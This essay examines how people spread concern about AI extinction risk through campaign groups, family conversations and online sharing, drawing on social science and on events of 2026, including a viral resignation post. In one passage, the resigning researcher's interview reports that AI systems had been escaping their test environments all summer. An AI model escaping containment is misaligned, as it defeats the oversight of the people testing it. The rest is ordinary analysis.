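Two members may have a better chance than one of bringing a hesitant friend into a group. PauseAI cites the sociologist Damon Centola's work on "complex contagion", which holds that people take a costly or controversial stand only after several people they trust have done so. Similarly, at Maria's dinner, one friend stayed silent until two others had spoken. A hesitant person with two friends in the group has already heard from both and will know people there.

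### Who goes through with it

The sociologist Doug McAdam found unusually good evidence on organizing through friends in the files of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that took mostly white students to Mississippi to register Black voters. Three civil rights workers were murdered in its first days. The organizers had kept the application forms, including those of accepted students who withdrew, so McAdam could compare 720 people who went with 239 who didn't.

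The students who went and those who applied but didn't go both believed in the cause. Those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have taken part in activism before, and these differences distinguished the two groups better than strength of conviction did. This is still a correlation, and students with activist friends may have been more determined in ways that an application form doesn't capture. The comparison also can't show how to interest people who haven't applied, because everyone in it already had.

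In later work that PauseAI summarizes, McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen found that a friend in the movement is most likely to draw someone in when joining fits how that person already sees themselves, and that other relationships may discourage joining. Someone worried about AI might have a friend who attends meetings but be put off by colleagues who find the subject embarrassing. PauseAI gives this as a reason to look respectable and to offer people a place where their worry is ordinary. Whether being around others who share the worry relieves distress is a separate question.

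Most of the volunteers who have described how they joined PauseAI did so before they found allies. One, a software developer, learned about AI risk from podcasts and joined after watching a video of a conference talk. At the next conference, in Brussels in February 2026, he first met people in person who shared his worry. He then quit his job, and has volunteered full time since March. Another, an Australian maths teacher, joined after reading forum posts and having some private discussions. These volunteers are hardly typical, since they were commenting on a forum post that asked for money, but their accounts suggest that someone worried about AI can join without first finding a friend who shares the worry.

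### Mobilizing people and training them

The political scientist Hahrie Han studied local chapters of two national organizations to find out why members were much more active in some than in others. In the weaker chapters, either a few dedicated people did nearly everything, or leaders asked as many people as possible for quick actions and expected little else. Han calls the second approach mobilizing. The strongest chapters mobilized people too, but they also trained members, gave them responsibility for part of the work and built relationships among them, which she calls organizing. Keen members are easier to train, so the training may not explain all of the difference.

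PauseAI cites Han and has clearly tried to follow her approach. Its guide has organizers give each volunteer a distinct role, and its leaders describe a system in which each organizer trains the next. After the Brussels conference, participants founded a Belgian group within weeks. PauseAI also mobilizes people, with a tool for sending a politician a personalized email in under a minute. This fits Han's findings, since the best chapters she studied both organized and mobilized.

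An Australian volunteer described spending about six hours on his first email to a politician. He went to his first meeting poorly prepared, and a staff member told him that AI policy wasn't the politician's department and that no constituent had ever raised it. He left "confused and demoralised". New volunteers in his group now get sample emails, and an experienced member will go with them to a first meeting or talk it over afterwards. This training is meant to help worried listeners act, the step that most affected the estimate of calls from twenty conversations.

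PauseAI has had more trouble with the first of the weaker patterns, dependence on a few people. It admits early groups sometimes ended because one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away. Miller ran the British group largely alone until 2025, and attributed an unusually small protest that February to having been busy. PauseAI's first full-time employee, who ran its organizing, left after a year. The German group now tries to make sure a local group can survive its leader's departure, but most of these arrangements are too new to judge.

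PauseAI also doesn't seem to have published how many of its recruits are still active after six months, the figure that would best test its practice against Han's. If, for example, one in ten of September's 681 sign-ups came to a meeting and half of those came back, that would be 34 people, or two per country. PauseAI said in June that newcomers were already arriving faster than it could take them in, so it may have lost many of those who came in the autumn.

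### The British record

The clearest sign of influence comes from Britain, where a critic pressed Miller for details. PauseAI UK helped arrange a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believed three MPs had used the group's notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later formally proposed an amendment that PauseAI UK had suggested for a cybersecurity bill, and asked for the group's help with questions in Parliament. When the critic asked about a film screening in Parliament that the group had listed among its achievements, Miller said about two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff had come.

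PauseAI UK's influence on the amendment is easier to trace than the effect of the calls against the moratorium on state AI laws, because the group supplied the wording and an MP took it up. Tabling an amendment doesn't make it law, but this case suggests that a small group can get a politician's attention on a subject few others are raising. PauseAI UK had paid staff as well as volunteers, though, and cost about £100,000 a year.

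### Whether AI safety needs a social movement

In June 2026, PauseAI argued for a mass movement in a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. It said that experts can convince politicians privately but give them no reason to act. Its example was Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI's position at the Brussels conference but asked for more public support. PauseAI argued that pressure from voters would make it easier for her to act on that agreement.

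One commenter answered that governments sometimes act on AI without public pressure, as the US administration did when it banned Anthropic's Fable model. Fournes conceded this but replied that a lasting international treaty is different, because it would have to survive industry lobbying and changes of government. He added that one president can undo what another did alone.

Several critics liked the idea of a movement but doubted that PauseAI should lead it. One noted that the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence had attracted far more support than PauseAI's similar statement, and wondered whether people agreed with a pause but didn't want to be associated with PauseAI. The institute's call had nearly 109,000 signatures by November 2025, about 150 times as many as the just over 700 PauseAI had reported two months earlier. Fournes attributed the gap to reach rather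 than reputation, since the institute had spent $17 million in 2024. PauseAI had operated on less than $600,000 in three years, so the institute's annual budget was roughly 85 times larger. That could explain much of the difference in signatures, although the institute also spends its money on many other things. Fournes also acknowledged that prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio keep their distance from PauseAI's campaigning.

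Another commenter refused to fund PauseAI Global because, he said, the head of PauseAI US had personally attacked other AI safety advocates. The organizations are legally separate, but he thought the public would judge them by their shared name. PauseAI US staff defended her for confronting people who work at AI companies. PauseAI Global promised to say more about the two organizations' history when Fournes returned from leave.

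Where the groups are matters more for the outcome. American and Chinese companies build the most advanced AI, and PauseAI Global has no group of its own in either country. One sympathetic commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to happen if it started with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted he had no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers replied that their country has good relations with Washington and trades heavily with China, and that they can't lobby Congress anyway. For most people the last reason is decisive, because they are constituents only where they live.

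#### Extinction or everyday harm

People disagree about what the movement should talk about. A supporter who attended the February march complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. PauseAI claimed that people worried about present harm had come to support a pause at the assembly after the march, but the supporter disputed this, saying the organizers had agreed on that demand beforehand. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. He said his group steers conversations with politicians back to extinction.

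*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, makes the opposite complaint. It cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while campaigners talked more about extinction. That doesn't show that the campaigners caused the fall, but it gives little reason to think their message works. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also questions whether protests about future superintelligence can draw large crowds without a broader coalition.

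PauseAI tries to do both. A campaign in 2026 began with jobs and moved on to catastrophe, which fits Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that messages about jobs did best. When Miller handed out flyers in London that autumn, people approached him every few minutes, mostly to talk about children's thinking skills and sloppy office work, though younger people talked more about AI killing everyone. At the November march, people carried placards reading "AI is an extinction threat", and the three marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* all talked about extinction. Reporters choose whom to quote, so this is only a hint that the message about extinction had lasted.

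#### A demand that is hard to change

Some commenters feared that an industry or a political party would take over a large movement and use it to push for weak rules that protect the biggest companies. They cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator, as an example of such a takeover. PauseAI answers that having a precise demand, "pause", in its name makes a takeover harder, because supporters would notice if the demand changed.

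Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the same rigidity is a defect, because useful AI policy will change as the technology does, and members who joined for one demand may treat any revision as betrayal and split. Both arguments seem right. A group that can't abandon its demand is hard to buy off, but it also can't change course if the demand turns out to be mistaken. PauseAI says that it would support a better policy if one appeared, but it has never had to tell thousands of members to stop asking for a pause.

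#### Long odds and short funding

PauseAI UK's hopes depend on growth far beyond anything it has achieved. In one scenario, an AI disaster that doesn't cause extinction brings a million people to a march in London, and the prime minister opens treaty negotiations. A critic put the chance of this at 0.5% by multiplying three rough guesses: a 50% chance that protests keep doubling, a 10% chance of such a disaster, and a 10% chance that the government responds. Miller put the chance of the disaster at 30% and thought a response fairly likely if it happened. If "fairly likely" means 50%, and the guess for protest growth stays the same, the result is 7.5%, fifteen times the critic's estimate. Neither figure accounts for whether other countries would sign the treaty or whether people would have marched without PauseAI.

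In another scenario, PauseAI UK has 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society. Miller put the chance of this at 20% with the group's existing staff and money, and 50% with ten staff. Even the lower estimate seems generous, since the group had about 100 people who reliably turned up.

PauseAI Global was also running out of money. In June, it expected its funds to last until October, and Fournes later said a donation should add two months. If no more money came in, he planned to go back to relying on volunteers. PauseAI Australia said its volunteers would carry on regardless. A local group can meet in a library for free, so a shortage mainly threatens the training and support that, according to Han's findings, keep people coming.

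### Other groups

People who don't want to join PauseAI have alternatives, especially in cities. Pull the Plug, which had about 300 members in October 2026, campaigns for democratic control of AI and is concerned mostly with present harm. Its *Let People Control AI* invites people to make placards at a London meeting on December 2, with food provided, before a march three days later. Another group, Stop the AI Race, announced rallies in about 20 cities in November, according to Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), and drew about 150 people in San Francisco. In Scotland, a century-old countryside charity that opposes some data centers went from 400 listed supporters to 4,000. Its members read up on cooling systems and the power grid, though catastrophe isn't their main concern.

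These groups might ask different things of a friend who comes along. PauseAI keeps to lawful protest. Members of Pull the Plug interrupt industry events. A bartender who had never taken direct action before filmed one of these interruptions, after growing more alarmed about AI over the summer. Stop AI, an American group, blocks office doors. In August 2026 a protester went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, according to Formosa Deportiva. Fournes calls such tactics "extremely counterproductive" because they let companies dismiss everyone who objects as a criminal. Anyone inviting a friend should find out beforehand what the group plans to do and tell the friend.

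## Sharing online: the resignation post of September 2026

People who would never join a campaign group may still share a warning online. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that "the people building AI" sincerely thought it might kill everyone before 2030. Five days later his first post had 169 million views and 164,000 reposts, as the blogger paddo reported in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). That is about as much reach as campaigners could hope for from a shared post, so it is a good case for asking how much ordinary sharers contribute.

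### From X to the dinner table

Coxon gave an interview to CNN's Anderson Cooper the same day and soon appeared on Fox News and MS NOW as well. Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI drew more than ten times its usual readership, according to the Wall Street Journal's report in the Hindustan Times. Nate Soares, who spoke at Harvard in March, sold more books that Wednesday than he usually sells in a week.

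By then people were also discussing the warning in private. A minister in Miami took questions about AI at a Bible study. In Texas, a software executive's teenage children asked over dinner whether the "Matrix world" was imminent. Daniel Roher, who had made a documentary about AI risk, got more calls from friends and family asking what he thought. They were treating him as an opinion leader, much as the two-step flow predicts. In a week like that, people known to follow AI may not need to raise the subject, because others will ask them.

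Patrece Lucas, a mental health counselor in Detroit, texted a link to the CNN interview to her group chats. Unlike CNN, she was reaching people who knew her and would answer her. A few friends agreed with her. Although the story was widely covered, others thought she was "the weird friend," she said, and didn't necessarily understand or believe it. She had sent the clip to support her argument that people trust AI too much and should use it less, so even the friends who agreed may not have started to worry about extinction.

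These accounts, like the story of the parents who questioned Gottheimer, can't show how common such conversations were. It's also unclear how many of the conversations began with something a friend had shared, since most of the people in the report could have heard about Coxon from the news.

### Why this warning spread

Other researchers had already said much the same thing. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Both men had worked on safety and Coxon hadn't, so Coxon's expertise doesn't explain the difference in views. His sincerity may have helped a little. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares,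 as he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026), so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the company's power.

His colleagues probably did more to spread the post. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. paddo thinks these replies are why the post spread so far, because they turned one man's claim into something closer to a disclosure. But Hubinger replied within hours, so nobody can tell how far the post would have spread without his reply.

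Coxon credits the timing. In an interview described in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he pointed out that AI systems had been escaping from their test environments all summer. Lichtenberg adds that most Americans had turned against new data centers earlier that year, which made them more inclined to think badly of AI companies.

Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive, and its story appeared 18 minutes before his thread. Some critics concluded that the post and its coverage were part of a campaign. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) attributes it to an organized network that Coxon had belonged to before he worked at either company. The Washington Post reported that people on the right had called him a plant "with little evidence", and that he denied working with any organization to promote the post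 beforehand. Althouse (2026) quotes this report in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* and finds his denial evasive.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has a more plausible explanation. He thinks that Coxon arranged the newspaper story and probably asked advocacy groups to share his posts, which is normal practice, but that nobody expected the response. A coordinated launch may explain the first few minutes, but not why this warning reached so many more people than the ones advocates had been promoting for years.

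#### How much the reposts added

Sharma's post got about 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours, or one for every 200 views. Coxon's got one for every 1,030 views, which suggests that it didn't spread mainly because readers were unusually keen to pass it on. The rest of the difference in reach presumably came from X's recommendations, politicians and celebrities with large followings, and news stories that sent readers to the post.

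This comparison is rough, because the figures cover different lengths of time and leave out people who quoted the post or sent it privately. Early reposts may also have prompted X to recommend it. But the average of 1,030 views per repost greatly overstates how many views an ordinary repost added. If half of the 169 million views came from recommendations and news coverage, and the 1,000 largest accounts brought in nine tenths of the rest, the other 163,000 reposts would have added about 52 views each. These proportions are invented, but about 50 views is a sensible guess for a repost by someone with a few hundred followers.

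X counts a view when it displays a post, whether or not anyone reads it, and someone who scrolls past twice can count twice. The Associated Press blurred the difference between views and people when it wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million "people" (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Fake accounts can also inflate the numbers. Menczer, in *AI Bots Are Swamping Social Media, Threatening Democracy*, describes a network of more than a thousand bots that interacted with each other to manipulate X's algorithm into promoting their posts. There is no good evidence that bots spread Coxon's warning, but researchers have lost access to the data they would need to check.

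### What one share can do

Most things people share online don't spread far. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012) traced how content and products spread on seven online services. The vast majority of chains were small and ended one step from the person who started them.

*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016), by Goel, Watts and two other colleagues, examined about a billion sharing events on Twitter to find out whether popular content spreads from friend to friend or from one big account to its followers. It measured the average number of steps between every two people in a chain. If one person sends something directly to 100 others, the average is about 2. If it passes through 101 people one at a time, the average is 34. Popular content mostly had a low average, and its popularity depended largely on the size of the biggest single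 broadcast. In Watts's earlier simulations, influential people had little advantage. Those simulations left out the mass media, which may be why they gave broadcasters so little importance.

When someone reposts a warning, therefore, usually nobody shares it further. The few people who see the repost may take the warning more seriously because of who sent it, so reposting may still be worthwhile.

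The best evidence for this comes from the 2010 American congressional elections. In *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) report that Facebook showed about 60 million adults a reminder to vote, along with photos of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. About 600,000 people saw the reminder without photos, and another 600,000 saw nothing. When the researchers checked voting records, they found that the reminder without photos had no detectable effect on turnout. They estimate that the version with photos produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through the friends of people who saw it.

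Almost all of the effect on friends came from close friends, whom the researchers identified by how often they interacted with the user on Facebook. The average user had about 149 friends, of whom only ten or so were close. A repeat of the experiment in the 2012 presidential election again raised turnout among close friends.

The 340,000 votes come to about one for every 180 users, so the effect on any one person was tiny. Friends who see that you clicked a button to say you voted also don't have to believe anything surprising. The experiment is a good reason to think about the ten people who know you well before you post to the other 139, but it doesn't show that those ten will accept a warning about extinction.

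They may need to hear it from more than one person. Damon Centola, whose work on complex contagion PauseAI cites, tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He assigned 1,528 volunteers anonymous "health buddies" online and emailed them whenever a buddy joined a health forum. In some networks, people's buddies were mostly connected to each other, so a person was likely to get several emails. In others, Centola connected people at random. Everyone had the same number of buddies in both, but about 54% joined the forum in the close-knit networks, compared with 38% in the random ones.

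The numbers won't carry over to families, because joining a free forum is easy and the buddies were strangers. But the result suggests that one person posting about AI five times is a poor substitute for two people the reader trusts each mentioning it once.

### Silence online and in person

The forum post recommends online discussion to people who are uncomfortable raising AI at home, on the assumption that speaking up is easier online. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'* (2014) found the opposite in a 2013 survey of 1,801 American adults about the Snowden leaks. While 86% were willing to discuss the leaks in person, only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them on those sites. Of the 14% who wouldn't discuss the leaks in person, 0.3%, or about one respondent, would have posted about them.

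Surveillance was an unusual subject, because people who feared that the government was reading their messages had a special reason not to post about it. The survey is also 13 years old, but later evidence is consistent with it. In a 2020 Pew survey, 70% of American social media users said they rarely or never posted about political or social issues. The analysis of 66 studies by Matthes and colleagues found no clear difference between online and offline settings in how much perceived support affected willingness to speak. None of this research is about AI, and it offers little evidence about private group chats like the ones Lucas used.

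### A post, a family chat and a link to one person

The three ways of sharing differ most in who sees the message and whether anyone answers. The numbers in the table are invented, except for the public post's audience, which is based on the rough guess about reposts.

| | Public post | Family chat | Link to one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who see it | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| How well they know the sender | Mostly not well | Well | Well |
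| Chance that each person replies | 1% | 15% | 60% |
| Expected replies | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Who sees the replies | Anyone | The whole family | Only the sender |

A public post reaches the most people but probably gets the fewest replies, and the sender has little control over who sees it. Protos' *Nate Silver says X is rigged* describes a randomized experiment with 5,000 American users in which X's algorithm changed which accounts people followed and showed them less traditional media. A post on X meant for a particular friend or relative may therefore never reach them.

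The family chat does better on replies in this example and is the only one of the three where relatives can easily back each other up. If a sister replies that she has been worrying about this too, the others have heard the concern from two people. But if the first reply is a joke, everyone also sees that.

Sending the link to one person takes more effort per reader, since the sender has to choose the person and should add a line about why. But that person can admit to being worried, or raise an objection, without an audience. On these figures, sending the link separately to three people would bring an average of 1.8 replies, more than posting it in the family chat.

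Who sends a link also affects whether people believe it. In a 2017 experiment by the Media Insight Project, 1,489 Americans saw a health article that a public figure had supposedly shared. Their trust in that person mattered more than whether the article came from the Associated Press or an invented outlet. The experiment didn't test articles shared by relatives, but trust in a relative probably matters too.

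People who share Coxon's posts can also add what the posts lacked, which is something for ordinary readers to do besides worry. His main request was for researchers at AI companies to demand different conditions (Fortune, 2026), but most of his readers don't work at one. Other people on social media urged readers to call their legislators, and someone who forwards the warning can include the phone number of the reader's representative.

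### Passing on what Coxon and Hubinger actually said

Even publishers introduced errors as the warning spread. Kiến Thức's *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030*, a Vietnamese news story, reported that Coxon had spent about five years at the two companies, but he had spent three. MindStudio's *The Anthropic Whistleblower Post* called him "Jacob Kaczynski" and said he had claimed that neither company understood the risks. He had actually written that people at Anthropic understood them well, and Yeniçağ's full Turkish translation, *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, included that statement.

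The wrong surname is harmless. Other mistakes would change what a listener believes about the danger:

| A version that could easily spread | What Coxon or Hubinger said |
|---|---|
| Anthropic puts the chance of extinction by 2030 above 10% | Hubinger gave this as his personal estimate, and for the next ten years |
| An insider caught Anthropic cutting corners on safety | Coxon said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat rivals, but feared that the pressure to race would lead to this |
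| AI researchers think AI will kill everyone | Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could, and that many at OpenAI hadn't taken in the danger |

Coxon's remark that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety appears well below the headline in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and many people who share the article won't read that far. In *Sharing without Clicking on News in Social Media*, Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2024) examined more than 35 million Facebook posts with links and estimated that people had shared about three quarters of the links without opening them.

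Exaggerated versions may also spread faster. In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi and two colleagues compared stories on Twitter that fact-checkers had judged true or false. People were 70% more likely to retweet the false ones, which the researchers think is because false stories are more novel. "Anthropic admits AI will kill us by 2030" is more striking than a personal estimate of more than 10% over ten years.

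Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" also needs care, because it sounds like all of them. The Journal described the view that AI will cause extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts. Lambert thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views, though perhaps not a majority, and he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. The security writer Hamiel (2026) calls the claim "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*. It is better to mention these critics first, since a relative who searches for Coxon's name will find them within minutes.

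The size of the audience isn't evidence that the warning is right. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. This can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one. Journalists repeated the warning many times that week, but Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) concedes that those covering the story had little idea how serious the threat was.

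Mistakes may go uncorrected for longer in a family chat than on X, where strangers are quick to point them out. The sender may be the only person in the chat who has read the original, so they are responsible for describing it accurately and correcting any mistakes they make. Priya, whose father thought AI catastrophe sounded like science fiction, could send him Coxon's thread with a short note: "This man just quit Anthropic because he thinks AI could kill everyone by 2030. One of his colleagues puts it at over 10% in the next ten years, and plenty of experts think that's much too high. What do you make of it?"

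## Strain on families and the emotional cost

Telling a relative that AI might kill everyone can frighten them, start a quarrel or leave the speaker lonelier. A single conversation has only a small expected benefit, so even modest harm could outweigh it. Most of what we know about these harms in conversations about AI comes from news reports and personal accounts from 2026. The measured evidence comes from studies of other worries, such as climate change and schoolchildren's everyday troubles.

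### Parents in September 2026

*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report, describes how Molly Kinder had just dropped her children off at school when she read on her phone that AI insiders thought the technology could cause human extinction. She stopped in her tracks. Kinder already worked on AI, having left the Brookings Institution to found an organization that deals with its effect on jobs. But she reacted as a mother and not as an expert, according to Vesti.bg, which carried the CNN report in Bulgarian. She cleared her schedule that morning and wrote about her fear in a long series of posts on X.

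Other parents asked for support in online forums, where some wrote that they felt guilty about having had a child. Some shared podcasts and articles in group chats while trying to decide whether they were overreacting. Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia with a three-year-old son, compared the worry to a constant quiet noise at the back of her mind, and has chosen to focus on her son.

A mother from North Carolina went to Washington with PauseAI US, showed congressional staff a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter, and asked what they were doing about the danger from AI. She ended every meeting in tears. She works as a therapist and asked CNN not to name her because she didn't want her own worry to affect her patients.

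The same news cheered up David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who has worried about extinction for more than 15 years. He felt more hopeful when the public took up the subject than he could remember feeling in all that time. Someone who has worried for years may feel better after a conversation that leaves a relative much worse, so the speaker's relief is a poor guide to how the conversation went.

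### What therapists see

Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, according to The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that about half the attendees at a recent workshop for therapists in Oregon said clients had raised existential fears about AI. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that Jenny and Justin Matthews, a married couple who treat anxiety in Minnesota, are seeing more clients who feel anxious about AI.

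Therapists mostly meet people who are already distressed, so these accounts can't show how common the fear is. Much of the distress is also about things other than that fear. Justin Matthews attributes a lot of it to uncertainty about jobs. Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026), summarizing a Washington Post report, quotes the head of Stanford's AI Index as saying that most anguish about AI concerns more immediate problems.

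In Thriveworks' *Survey*, roughly one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety, but Thriveworks sells therapy, and people could have meant anything from job losses to fake videos. The company also cites a study of more than 20,000 American adults in *JAMA Network Open*, in which people who used AI more had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, but that finding is about AI use rather than fear of AI. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many people suffer lasting distress because they expect an AI catastrophe.

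The Matthewses advise anxious clients to limit how much they read about AI and to focus on what they can control until there is "more concrete, undeniable information". Campaigners ask for nearly the opposite. Waiting for undeniable information is a bad way to judge the danger, because the information could arrive too late to prevent a catastrophe. But the advice makes sense for someone who can't sleep, since another hour of reading at midnight won't make anyone safer. Other experts quoted in The Week recommend doing what you can in your own life or in public life, which is easier to combine with campaigning.

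### Quarrels about chatbots

By Thanksgiving, journalists were treating AI as a subject that could spoil a family dinner. In *How to talk AI around the Thanksgiving table* (2026), NPR asked how relatives could have a "productive, fact-based conversation" about it. The New York Times published a guide to talking with family about "A.I. doom". The conservative site Twitchy mocked the guide in *NYTimes Out* (2026), joking that something had to replace climate change as the latest reason to think we are all going to die. Readers who agree with Twitchy may suspect that a relative who brings up extinction is repeating talking points from the newspaper.

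Reporters mostly describe families quarrelling over the use of AI rather than over extinction. Omni's *Efter Trump och abort*, a Swedish summary of a Wired report, describes Sophie, a 27-year-old in North Carolina who has never used ChatGPT or Claude and worries that AI will make people worse at thinking for themselves. Several of her relatives are enthusiastic users, and she was dreading the holiday. Autostraddle's *Things To Do When Your Family Tries To Talk To You*, a humorous list from the 2025 holidays, recommends answering such relatives with a long scream.

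A relative who likes ChatGPT may take criticism of it as criticism of how they work. Relatives have less reason to take a warning about extinction personally, unless they work for an AI company, but they would have to accept a much bigger claim. If a niece raises both at once, her uncle may hear the warning as one more complaint about his chatbot. She could avoid this by saying at the start that she is worried about systems more powerful than the one he uses.

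Matt Lundquist, a psychologist in New York, told Wired that fights about AI are often less about the technology than about generations' different prospects. A graduate who can't find a first job may resent an aunt's enthusiasm for AI when it will never threaten her pension. Lundquist advised avoiding the subject over the holiday unless relatives are genuinely curious about each other's views.

Following Lundquist's test could keep the argument from people who have never heard it, but a relative with no curiosity is hard to persuade anyway, and the estimate of calls to Congress already favored friends who are interested. The test also applies to speakers, who aren't ready for the conversation if they don't want to know why a relative disagrees.

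### Accounts from people who work on AI risk

One man had worked on AI risk for a couple of years at a grantmaking organization before he began to feel, and not just think, that AI might soon transform everyone's lives. During a Passover visit, he found it too hard to sit with people he loved and say nothing about it. He wrote his family a letter explaining where he thought AI could be headed, and later published it for others considering similar conversations. He described how difficult the past months had been for him, but not how his family took the letter. One reader of his account replied that they had recently ruined Greek Easter, apparently by raising the same subject. A letter at least lets relatives read at their own pace and choose whether to reply.

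Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for serious risks, posted an open letter to his family on X before Thanksgiving. He wanted them to know how worried he was and to prepare. According to the news story *Worse than Covid?* (2026), he saw about a 20% chance that people would not be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. He asked them to store about two weeks of food and water and to keep cash at home in case online banking failed.

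A full pantry would help if a cyberattack closed the banks and shops for a week, though it wouldn't save anyone from extinction. Stocking it also gives frightened relatives a task they can finish in an afternoon.

The fullest account of friction comes from a Swede who speaks publicly about AI risk. When friends who don't share his view ask what he has been doing, they become kinder as his answer gets darker. This annoys him because he wants to talk about a danger to everyone. They don't think the danger is real, so they treat his state of mind as the problem.

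He has tried changing the subject, which avoids conflict but wastes what he sees as a chance to warn someone. He has tried ignoring the sympathy and talking about policy, but his friends then ask about China, Trump or market forces. They tend to win the argument, since he has no easy answers and they have no stake in finding any. He has also told friends that they were talking past each other, and that they had as much reason as he did to work on the problem. At least one of those conversations became unpleasant, and he still hasn't found an approach he is happy with.

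His friends are behaving reasonably, given what they believe. He admits that he would probably sound condescending himself if a devout friend wanted advice on saving a relative from hell. Telling people that they are in danger too won't resolve the disagreement when they dispute that the danger exists. He might do better to accept their sympathy, give a short answer and ask whether they want to hear his reasons. If they don't, he has lost little, because they weren't going to help him solve the problem in that conversation.

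### Whether talking brings relief

The psychologist Bernard Rimé found that people tell someone about most of their emotional experiences and that this tends to bring them closer to the listener. Talking doesn't by itself bring recovery, although many people assume it makes a fear easier to bear. In experiments by Emmanuelle Zech and Rimé, people who talked about an upsetting event said afterwards that it had done them good, but the event still upset them as much as similar events upset people who had talked about something trivial.

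According to Rimé, comfort soothes people for a while, but lasting relief requires them to see the event differently, for instance by giving up a goal or finding new meaning in what happened. Much of this research dealt with past events. An AI catastrophe may still happen, and any week's news can revive the fear, so recovery may be even harder.

Hearing about someone's emotions also affects the listener. Véronique Christophe and Rimé found that people who heard an emotional story usually told someone else about it, especially if it moved them strongly. This is encouraging for campaigners, because a frightened listener may well pass the warning on, but the speaker can't control who hears it next, which might be a child or an anxious friend.

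Friends can also make each other feel worse. The psychologist Amanda Rose uses the term co-rumination for repeatedly discussing the same troubles, guessing at causes and dwelling on bad feelings. She and two colleagues followed 813 American schoolchildren for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start grew closer to their friends, but they also became more depressed and anxious. Boys who co-ruminated more also grew closer to their friends, but without the increase in depression and anxiety.

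That study was observational and covered everyday troubles, so it is only weak evidence about what happens when adults worry together about AI. AI risk lends itself to co-rumination, since there is always fresh news and nobody can settle the main question. Two friends who notice they have had the same conversation three times could agree to take some action before having it again, or to talk about something else.

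### Whether taking part in a campaign brings relief

In a study published in 2022, Sarah Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 284 students in the United States about climate anxiety, depression and activism. Students whose climate anxiety interfered with their thinking and emotions tended to have more symptoms of depression. This link was weaker among students who took part in collective action, such as campaigning with a group, but not among those who acted alone, for example by saving energy at home.

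Schwartz and colleagues questioned the students only once, so those who were coping better may have had more energy for meetings. Distress could also lead people to activism. Matthew Ballew and colleagues reported in 2024 that Americans who felt distressed about climate change were more likely to take collective action. An experiment could separate these explanations by inviting a random half of a group of worried people to join a campaign, then comparing the two halves' anxiety several months later.

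Action can be painful while it lasts, as the mother from North Carolina found, and it can also disappoint. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, compares despair about AI with depression over climate change, in which action may feel "futile". A campaign group probably protects its members best when its meetings end with tasks they believe in. An evening spent exchanging bad news is closer to co-rumination, even if a campaign group organizes it.

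### The cost of one more call

Nobody knows how often a conversation about AI catastrophe leaves a listener badly shaken, so the rates of distress in the table are invented. The table combines them with the earlier formula for calls to Congress. A "bad week" is one in which the listener sleeps poorly or can't concentrate because of what they heard.

| Listeners | Extra calls per 100 conversations | Bad weeks per 100 conversations | Bad weeks per extra call |
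|---|---|---|---|
| Adults of every opinion | 1 | 5 | 5 |
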